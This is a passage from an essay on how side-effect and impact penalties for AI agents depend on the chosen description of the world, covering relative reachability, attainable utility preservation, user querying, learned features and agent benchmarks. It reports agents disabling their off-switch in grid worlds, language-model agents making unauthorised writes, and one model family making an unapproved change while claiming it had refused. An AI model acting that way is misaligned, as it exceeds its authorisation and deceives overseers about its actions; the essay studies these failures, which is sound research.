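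Suppose two lamps are on and the task requires lamp A to be off. One plan switches off only lamp A, and another switches off both. The baseline is the state with both lamps on, and the table gives each plan's distance from it in two vocabularies.

| Plan | Variables "A is on" and "B is on" | Variables "A is on" and "the lamps match" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off only A | 1 | 2 |
| Switch off both | 2 | 1 |

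If the plans are otherwise equally good, an agent with the second list will switch off lamp B only to keep the lamps matching. Both lists can express the same facts, so the difference in behaviour comes from the choice of variables, just as circumscription's conclusions depend on the choice of minimised predicates.

Recoding the state gives slightly less freedom here. If the variables describe the state completely, the baseline is at distance zero and every other state is at a positive distance, so no recoding can penalise the baseline. But one can reduce any other state's distance to 1 by choosing variables so that only one of them differs between that state and the baseline. If the variables don't describe the state completely, some changes carry no penalty.

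*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper, warned that side-effect penalties "may be very sensitive to the representation of the state" and to the choice of distance measure. Its example is a spinning fan. If the state includes the angle of the blades, it changes constantly, but if it includes only whether the fan is running, it stays the same.

Armstrong and Levinstein started from the observation that, at the level of particles, everything an AI does or fails to do changes the world. They therefore proposed to divide the possible worlds into cells and treat all the worlds in a cell as equivalent. The values of a huge number of variables would determine the cells. Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their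 penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V ranges over the cells and X is the event that someone successfully switches the AI on. R is therefore the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell.

The idea was that a powerful AI could not take control of the world without disturbing some of a set of millions or billions of diverse variables. The variables do not need precise definitions, but Armstrong and Levinstein still thought that choosing them required care. The list can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, which depends directly on whether the AI is on, but it can include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Lindner and colleagues read the paper as emphasising that the description of the state must be meaningful.

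A longer list of variables makes it harder to overlook something, but does not determine how much weight each one should have. *Low impact versus low side effects* gives the example of an AI that is trying to cure cancer while the surface of Venus becomes one degree warmer. If the aim is to avoid harmful side effects, the temperature of Venus should have a low weight because the change hardly matters. If the aim is to contain a powerful AI, it should have a very high weight, because only an immensely powerful AI could warm a distant planet.

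Physics does not supply suitable weights either. *Worrying about the Vase* objects that random effects throughout the universe would dominate a distance based on the positions of particles. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) relates an argument that an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth would shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years, and that killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison.

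Lindner and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, a chemical plant whose AI is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the penalty's weight, β, doesn't solve this, since a high weight shuts down the plant and a lower one still allows the toxic reaction. The penalty needs a variable for toxicity, and the designer has to know that before the waste does any harm.

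If the variables are too fine, the penalty can stop influencing the agent's choices. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a penalty for the number of variables an agent affects. Every event slightly influences all later ones, so in a fine enough description every action affects every variable and gets the same maximum penalty. *Low impact* points out that this could happen after testing, if an AI that started with a coarse model of the world adopted a finer one. Lindner and colleagues likewise note that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its own features, in which case the designer would no longer control how fine they are.

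Researchers still define side effects using lists of variables. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) had agents in small grid worlds learn skills that each change one target variable. They define a skill's side effects as the expected number of other variables whose values differ between its start and its end. In training, they penalise a weighted distance over all variables except the target.

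One of their grid worlds contains resources to collect and three plants to avoid, with a separate variable for whether each plant has been destroyed. Unlike agents with skills from the other methods tested, agents with these skills avoided the plants even when their reward for the final task did not depend on the plants. In another world, where the agent can track mud across the floor, agents that had learned their skills without the penalty failed at the task.

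Colaço Carr and colleagues scale the weights so that the largest possible change in any one variable incurs the same penalty, which is 10 for two of their three algorithms. Each plant has its own variable, so destroying one incurs a penalty of 10. If a single variable had counted the destroyed plants from zero to three, the penalty for destroying one would have been only 10/3. Neither description is obviously wrong, and the mud world does use a count of muddy cells. Destroying a plant that had no variable would incur no penalty. Colaço Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on variables defined in advance and hope to extend it to other ways of dividing up states.

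### Relative reachability

A penalty based on distance also treats reversible and irreversible effects alike, as Krakovna pointed out in a 2018 summary for the Future of Life Institute. She and her colleagues wanted a measure that accounts for reversibility and does not rely on predefined state features.

They define the reachability R(x; y) of a state y from a state x as the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. If γ is less than 1, states that take longer to reach count as less reachable. If γ is 1 and the agent's actions have deterministic effects, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y at all and 0 if it can't.

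One could simply penalise making the baseline unreachable. But then breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one, because one broken vase is enough to make the baseline unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

This is the average, over all states x in the set S, of how much less reachable x is from the current state s than from the baseline b. States that have become more reachable add nothing.

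They compared the measures in a grid world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side, where it can still be moved. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the starting position exactly, so the simpler measure gives both routes the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because it puts more states out of reach, and the agent took the longer route.

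A room with an intact vase and a sealed letter shows how this measure depends on the description. The agent can break the vase or open the letter, but can't undo either. Reachability is 0 or 1, and the baseline is the room before the agent acts.

If the vase is either intact or broken and the letter either sealed or opened, there are four states, all reachable from the baseline. Breaking the vase makes the two states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4. Opening the letter makes the two states with a sealed letter unreachable, so the penalty is also 2/4.

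Now suppose the description distinguishes nine ways for the vase to be broken, and a vase broken in one way can't later be broken in another. The vase has ten possible conditions and the letter has two, which makes 20 states. After the agent breaks the vase, it stays broken in that way and only the letter can change, so only two states are still reachable and the penalty is 18/20. Opening the letter rules out the ten states with a sealed letter, so the penalty is 10/20. If the description instead distinguishes nine ways of opening the letter, the two penalties are swapped.

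| What the description records | States | Cost of breaking the vase | Cost of opening the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way of breaking, one of opening | 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Nine ways of breaking, one of opening | 20 | 18/20 | 10/20 |
| One way of breaking, nine of opening | 20 | 10/20 | 18/20 |
| The letter only, with one way of opening | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent that has to either open the letter or break the vase will open the letter under the second description and break the vase under the third. Under the last description, it can break the vase without penalty.

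Of the 18 states lost by breaking the vase under the second description, only two contain an intact vase. In the other 16, the vase is broken in some other way. Most of the penalty is therefore for losing the chance to break the vase differently, which nobody wants to preserve.

In general, if the description records k ways of breaking the vase, the penalty for breaking it is k/(k+1), regardless of how the description treats the letter. With enough detail about shards and torn envelopes, both acts receive a penalty of almost 1, and the measure barely distinguishes them. Dividing the weight of the broken states among the nine ways does not help. If the states with an intact vase keep half the total weight and each way of breaking it gets a ninth of the other half, the penalty for breaking the vase is 17/18.

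Relative reachability removes part of the dependence on vocabulary. Its formula refers only to states and to how easily the agent can get from one to another, so replacing the variables with others that distinguish the same states does not change the penalty. With two lamps that the agent can switch on and off freely, both plans have a penalty of zero in either vocabulary if γ is 1. Adding an exact copy of a variable does not change the penalty either, because it creates no new states. Splitting or merging states can still change it, just as splitting "colourful" into "red or blue or green" changed the results of maximum entropy.

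The designer therefore still has to decide which differences make two states distinct. A contributor to the discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* wrote that relative reachability had shown them how much the division into states must reflect human values. Another pointed out that an agent unable to perceive air molecules would ignore their positions, as people do, but that poisonous gas can also be hard to perceive. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna doubted that a useful measure could avoid human preferences altogether. She thought they could enter through the description of states, the weights on reachable options, or both.

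### Penalised, ignored and forbidden changes

Circumscription can imitate a penalty over variables by minimising a predicate "changed", which is true of a variable if its value differs from the baseline. Penalised variables then resemble minimised predicates. Ignored variables resemble varying predicates, as do the variables that Colaço Carr and colleagues exempt because a skill is supposed to change them.

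A variable that the agent is forbidden to change does not correspond to a fixed predicate. Suppose the agent can do its task only by breaking the vase, opening the letter or doing both, and we always minimise changes to the letter. The table shows which outcomes remain under different treatments of the vase.

| Treatment of the vase | Remaining outcomes |
|---|---|
| Minimised | only the vase broken; only the letter opened |
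| Varying | only the vase broken |
| Fixed | only the vase broken; only the letter opened |
| An axiom forbids breaking it | only the letter opened |

Fixing a predicate only restricts which outcomes we compare, so it does not protect the vase. We would express a ban on breaking the vase as an axiom in circumscription, because a ban removes outcomes.

A closer counterpart to a fixed predicate is a chance event that must turn out the same way in the actual history and the baseline. Krakovna described a case with a 10% probability that somebody will come in and eat the sushi. The agent should not take the sushi away if the person comes, or destroy it if nobody does. Her tentative solution for simulations was to use the same random seed, the number that determines all the chance events, for both histories, so that the person comes in both or in neither. She was not satisfied with this because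 it is unclear how it would work in the real world.

A penalty also adds up changes, whereas circumscription compares them by set inclusion. Suppose one plan breaks the vase, while another opens the letter and scratches the table. Circumscription keeps both plans because neither set of changes contains the other. With equal weights, the plan that breaks the vase has the lower penalty, but tripling the weight of the vase gives the other plan the lower penalty. The ten added fridgeons were able to reverse a comparison because the penalty counts changes.

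Circumscription nevertheless keeps exactly the plans that some choice of positive weights would select, provided that there are finitely many plans, all of them do the task equally well, and every variable has two values. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing among these plans. A plan with the lowest total penalty is always minimal by inclusion, because a plan that made only some of its changes would have a lower penalty. Conversely, any plan that is minimal by inclusion has the lowest penalty when the variables it changes have tiny weights and all the others have large ones. Any plan with a different set of changes must then change at least one of the heavily weighted variables, since otherwise its changes would be a proper subset of this plan's.

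A penalty can also compete with the task. Circumscription keeps the axioms true in every model, however many abnormalities this requires, but an agent with a penalty may abandon the task if the penalty is too high, or cause great damage if the reward is high enough. To prevent such damage, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed capping the task reward but not the penalty.

### How much a wrong distance can matter

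Designers can't be sure of choosing the right distance, so they need to know how much harm a wrong one can do. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) study penalties based on a distance between states, and prove that the size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. They also prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy that is optimal under one penalty to remain optimal when the penalty is misspecified, and provide error bounds for optimal policies in other cases.

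Naiff and Goel give a formula for a penalty whose total depends only on the final state. The penalty at each step is γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ, where dₜ is the distance from the baseline at time t and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the penalty is positive when the distance grows and negative when it shrinks, so distances of 0, 1, 3 and 1 give penalties of 1, 2 and −2, which add up to the final distance of 1. With discounting, the intermediate distances still cancel, and the total penalty for an agent that starts at the baseline is γᵀd_T, where T is the last step. An agent that opens a door and closes it again has a total penalty of zero if the final state matches the baseline.

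Suppose only the final distance matters, and two distance measures never differ by more than ε. Replacing one with the other then changes the total for any policy by at most βε, so a policy that is best under the first measure is at most 2βε worse than the best policy under the second. If a designer's distance measure is nearly right, the agent's choices will therefore be nearly as good as they could have been.

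But a small change in the description can produce a large difference in distance. Suppose the right description records nine ways of opening the letter, and the designer instead recorded nine ways of breaking the vase. The penalty for each act is then wrong by 8β/20, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.8β. An agent that must do one or the other opens the letter, for which the right description gives a penalty of 18β/20, when breaking the vase would have given 10β/20. Its loss is 0.4β, two-fifths of the largest penalty relative reachability allows. The designer needs an estimate of ε to use the bound, but a designer who has left the vase out of the description has no reason to suspect that ε is large.

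## Choosing the description by lost abilities, by asking people or by learning

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried to avoid writing the list of variables for a side-effect penalty by hand. They measured what an agent could still achieve, had it ask its user which changes were allowed, or took the features from a neural network.

### Measuring abilities instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, assume that designers will get an agent's reward wrong at first and correct it later. The correction only helps if the agent has not already destroyed something that the right goal requires. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, so their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals in its place. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing how well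 it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Because of the division by the sum on the right, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten doesn't change the penalty. Relative reachability is roughly AUP with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state, except that it counts only losses. AUP also counts gains, because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

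Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about which side effects were bad. The agent still avoided all five faults, including pushing a box into a corner and disabling the off-switch. In the world with the box, about five random goals were enough. This version of the agent had a perfect model of its world and compared outcomes several steps ahead, but a version without a model disabled the off-switch.

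Relative reachability failed two of the tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains. The tests are therefore not evidence that random goals are better than reachability.

Turner has since argued that impact is something that happens to agents, so measuring the state of the world is a mistake. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would greatly change the state of the universe but matter to no one. If impact depended on the description of the world, learning physics should change how large a $20,000 bonus seems, but the bonus is as big a deal to someone who has no idea what matter is made of as it is to a physicist.

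This is a plausible account of what people mean by a big effect. But calculating a penalty requires particular goals, and each goal assigns rewards to things under some description. In the grid worlds, those things are states, so the penalty again depends on how the world is divided into states.

The room with the vase and the sealed letter shows how much. Suppose there are many random goals and the agent is so patient that only the best state it can reach counts. The best of n random rewards between 0 and 1 is n/(n+1) on average. With four states, this is 4/5 before the agent acts. After it breaks the vase, only two states are reachable and the average is 2/3, so the agent has lost a sixth of its ability. The same calculation for finer descriptions gives these penalties, before multiplying by λ:

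| What the description records | Breaking the vase | Opening the letter |
|---|---|---|
| One way of breaking, one of opening | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Nine ways of breaking, one of opening | 3/10 | 1/22 |
| One way of breaking, nine of opening | 1/22 | 3/10 |
| Nine ways of each | 9/110 | 9/110 |

Under the second and third descriptions, the agent makes the same choices with AUP as with relative reachability. The two measures differ in the last row, where relative reachability gives each act a penalty of 9/10 and AUP gives only about 0.08, because ten states remain and a random goal usually has a good alternative among them. Adding detail about both objects therefore makes relative reachability penalise irreversible acts heavily and AUP penalise them very little.

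Turner answers that, outside grid worlds, the goals can be about the agent's observations instead of states of the world. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that has power and stays switched on, so a large gain or loss of power would show up even with arbitrary goals. This argument is stronger for an agent that disables its off-switch than for one that breaks a vase, because breaking a vase barely affects the agent's power. Observations also depend on the agent's sensors. If its camera never shows the letter, opening the letter doesn't affect which images the agent can obtain. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's dissertation, reprints the work on AUP.

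If the designer chooses the auxiliary goal deliberately, the result need not depend on how the description divides up states. Suppose the only goal is to have an intact vase. Breaking the vase then removes all of the agent's ability to achieve that goal, and opening the letter removes none, however many kinds of shards the description distinguishes. But the designer has to think of the vase beforehand. Lindner and colleagues note that auxiliary goals let designers express which side effects they mind, and that designers can make the same mistakes in specifying these goals as in specifying a reward.

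One could test whether a set of goals captures what people care about by describing the same room in more detail, drawing new goals and comparing the penalties. If the ranking of acts changes but people's judgments of them do not, the penalty is measuring something other than what people care about.

### Asking which features may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) let the user decide which features of the world an agent may change. The agent sorts features into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown, and it treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the agent has to work out which questions are worth asking.

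In their example, a robot must turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route would dirty a carpet. Two slower routes each require moving a box and opening a door. The slowest route goes around the boxes but still through the door. The house contains another box and another door, but changing them would never help, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

To find the relevant features, the algorithm first plans as if every unknown feature were free, and records which ones the best plan changes. It then locks different subsets of these features and plans again, adding any further features that the new plans change. It stops when it has covered every subset and has no more features to add. Zhang and colleagues prove that this finds every plan that would be best under some set of answers. The example has four relevant features and so 16 subsets, 11 of which the algorithm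 can skip because it has already found the best plan for them.

If the agent may ask about only k features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it knows a safe route that takes ten minutes. A route across the carpet would take four minutes and one through the door six, but the agent can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. The agent then takes the ten-minute route, when asking about the door would have led to the six-minute one, so its regret is four minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, and its regret is six minutes. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

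Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, each a separate feature. Like exhaustive search, their algorithm always found a question with the smallest worst-case regret, but it took much less time as k grew. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the agent could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The experiments calculated the quality of the questions, so they provide no evidence about how well people would answer them.

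In circumscription, a free feature would be a varying predicate, and an axiom would protect a locked one. Unknown features have no counterpart, not even minimised predicates, because minimisation accepts a change if the task is impossible without it, whereas this agent would rather not do the task. If the user answers no questions, the agent may therefore have no plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020). Their agent asks as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

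The user sorts the features but does not choose them. Suppose again that two lamps are on and the task is to switch off lamp A. If the features are "A is on" and "B is on", the first is free and the second unknown. The cautious agent treats the unknown feature as locked, so it leaves lamp B on. If the features are instead "A is on" and "the lamps match", the second is still unknown, so the agent preserves it by switching off lamp B as well, which is a side effect.

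Asking the user doesn't solve this. If the user says that the lamps need not match, both features are free and the agent may do anything to either lamp. No way of sorting these two features lets the agent switch off lamp A but forbids it to touch lamp B. The user would have to give a conditional answer, such as "the lamps may stop matching, but only if A is the one that goes off". Zhang and colleagues discuss conditions of this kind, such as that a door may be open as long as the robot closes it by the end. But the number of cases to plan for can then grow to the size of the whole state space.

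An agent also can't ask about a feature that its model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that pushes a box over a rug because its model doesn't include the dirt this leaves, and proposes learning about such effects from the user's feedback. This helps when somebody notices the omission.

Showing users the outcomes their answers permit would be a better check than asking about more features. If someone has agreed that the lamps need not match but objects when lamp B goes out, the agent has misunderstood their answer.

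### Features learned from images

Random goals over individual states are impractical in a large world, where an agent would almost never find the one state that a given goal rewards most. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, therefore took the auxiliary goal from a neural network. They used *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The designers also want it to leave the green patterns alone, but it gets no reward for doing so.

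The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. Turner and colleagues used the images from this phase to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compressed each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty.

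They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and two that had different penalties. One of these two used a random weighted sum of the pixels as its auxiliary reward, and the other was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares each agent's side effects with those of the agent that had no penalty.

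| Task | Learned feature | Random sum of pixels | Penalty for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly fewer | low, but less task reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | lower than with the learned feature, but less task reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | slightly more than with the learned feature | lower than with the learned feature, but less task reward |
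| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 52% | usually no task reward at all |

The learned feature reduced side effects in every task, and in the last one the agent also collected 11% more task reward than without a penalty. In the first three tasks, penalising every changed cell often protected the green patterns better. Little else changed in those tasks, so the total number of changed cells was a good measure of damage to the green ones. Once yellow cells appeared spontaneously, this penalty also counted changes unrelated to the green patterns, and the agent wandered without doing its task.

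These results don't show that the network had learned the concept of a green pattern. It received shrunken images converted to brightness values, and nobody identified what its single number represented. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal can serve as a warning. If this is right, the feature doesn't have to match what people meant, but the method wouldn't protect things people value if the agent's future options don't depend on them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that distant effects might not show up in the agent's auxiliary values.

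They also compared encodings with 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. In most settings, larger encodings led to more side effects, apparently because the agent found the goals harder to learn. When every episode used a new level, however, 16 numbers gave promising results, and a single number may have been too few to describe so many levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised them because more goals had helped in the small grid worlds. The designer therefore also has to choose the encoding size and the number of goals, and there is no theory yet of how to do so.

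Editing the images would test the feature directly. If the feature tracks green patterns, removing one should change the agent's attainable reward, and removing a yellow cell should not. *Asking without Telling* (2020), a study of language models, illustrates why such tests are needed. It found that the encodings in two models, BERT and ELMo, partly matched categories that linguists use, such as whether a name refers to a person, but also contained distinctions that those categories lacked, such as between large and small numbers. Someone who wants to use such an encoding in a penalty still has to find the right distinction in it.

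### Concepts that translate between models

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when two reasoners must share a concept. They consider latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that are not directly observed, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers.

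Wentworth and Lorell require each variable to satisfy mediation, which means that once we know its value, observing X₁ gives us no more information about X₂. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that we can determine its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. They prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent.

If both observations reveal the value of Alice's variable, it is something they have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his variable, because once we know X₁, it gives no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂. Bob's variable is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's only if each observation alone determines hers.

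The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. We can estimate it from any sizeable region, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one region teaches us almost nothing about those in a distant one. The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

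Temperature is a natural latent of a gas but the position of each molecule is not, so a side-effect penalty on natural latents might ignore air molecules without anyone having to exclude them. It would not necessarily ignore irrelevant details of larger objects. If X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of a broken vase and both show how the shards lie, a natural latent has to distinguish all nine ways of breaking the vase.

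The theorem also doesn't determine which predicates are primitive. If two photographs each show both lamps, the pair "A is on, B is on" is a natural latent. So is the pair "A is on, the lamps match", because each pair determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents for the same observations are equivalent in this way. But circumscription and distances over variables can give different results for equivalent pairs, so equivalence isn't enough for them. We could single out "B is on" with two photographs of lamp B alone, or "the lamps match" with two sensors that detect only whether the lamps match. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe.

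They also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about these observations, which rules out the disagreement over grue. Let X₁ be a stone's colour before the critical time and X₂ its colour afterwards. If Alice and Bob agree that stones keep their colour, "green" and "blue" are the values of a natural latent, and Bob's concepts translate into Alice's whatever he calls them. But someone who projects "grue" expects green stones to turn blue, so the theorem doesn't apply to Alice and that person.

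Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires that some quantity can be calculated with certainty from either observation and that the observations are independent once we know that quantity. Most interesting cases meet these conditions only approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This makes it more likely that a network has a concept close to "broken", but doesn't identify which of its variables that is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables. Evidence that a variable matches the word would have to come from cases where the candidate variables differ, such as a vase taken apart for cleaning, which has changed shape but is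 not broken. If people's use of the word follows one variable in such cases, including unfamiliar ones, that variable is probably what they meant.

### Lists of permitted changes in tests of language-model agents

Language-model agents that use office software act on databases, which already have named tables, rows and columns. Recent tests of these agents use that vocabulary instead of learning one. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares a database before and after a task and checks every record the agent inserted, deleted or updated against the expected changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database in each of 507 cases with a correct final state for that task. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld, a test environment that simulates everyday apps, checks the final database with manually written assertions. *LegacyWorld* (2026) accepts only the intended changes, but looks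 for unexpected ones only among the files, rows and application states it monitors.

The test in *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) comes closest to a circumscription policy. It ignores columns that change by themselves, such as timestamps, permits the changes listed for each task, and treats any other change as unauthorised. The ignored and permitted changes resemble varying predicates, and an axiom would forbid the rest. Listing what may change is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong, at least for a narrow task.

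The result still depends on the database's design. Suppose an agent is allowed to close one support ticket, and the database also stores the number of open tickets. Closing the ticket changes that number, so the test reports an unauthorised change unless the list includes the number too. The stored number causes the same problem as "the room is lit" did when it became a frame fluent. Comparing final states also misses any change that the agent made and then reversed.

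Some damage is hard to describe in terms of database columns. In one of Khurdi's tasks, the agent must not make a change to a computer system until a board has approved it. The command that makes the change is reversible, because another command can reset the column. But Khurdi counts making the change without approval as irreversible, because resetting the column doesn't supply the missing approval. Under a measure based only on which database states remain reachable, the act would count as harmless. Every model family that Khurdi tested made the change without approval at least once. One family did so while stating that it had refused, which can be detected by comparing databases but not by reading the agent's own report.

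*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks each successful write (an action that changes something, such as sending an email) instead of the final state. Each of its 201 tasks has a list of the writes that the user has authorised, plus a small allowance for bookkeeping. If a request is ambiguous, the list is empty and the agent should ask first. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal included an unauthorised write. For ambiguous requests, 38.8% of runs included one, even though the models had been instructed to ask. In a smaller study of three models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised writes by 52–71% but lowered task completion by 13–17 percentage points.

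Moving the boundary so that only writes visible outside the organisation count halves the share of runs with an unauthorised write, from 15.2% to 7.6%. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) varies another part of the setting that most tests hold constant, measuring the damage from agents' mistakes across nine database systems with different permissions and means of recovery.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested whether its lists matched what people would allow. Three annotators who had not worked on the benchmark judged a sample of writes without seeing its verdicts. The paper reports that a clear majority agreed on 78 writes and matched the benchmark on 72 of those. On some other writes, the annotators reached no majority. They also thought the agent needed to ask for clarification in only 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark classed as ambiguous.
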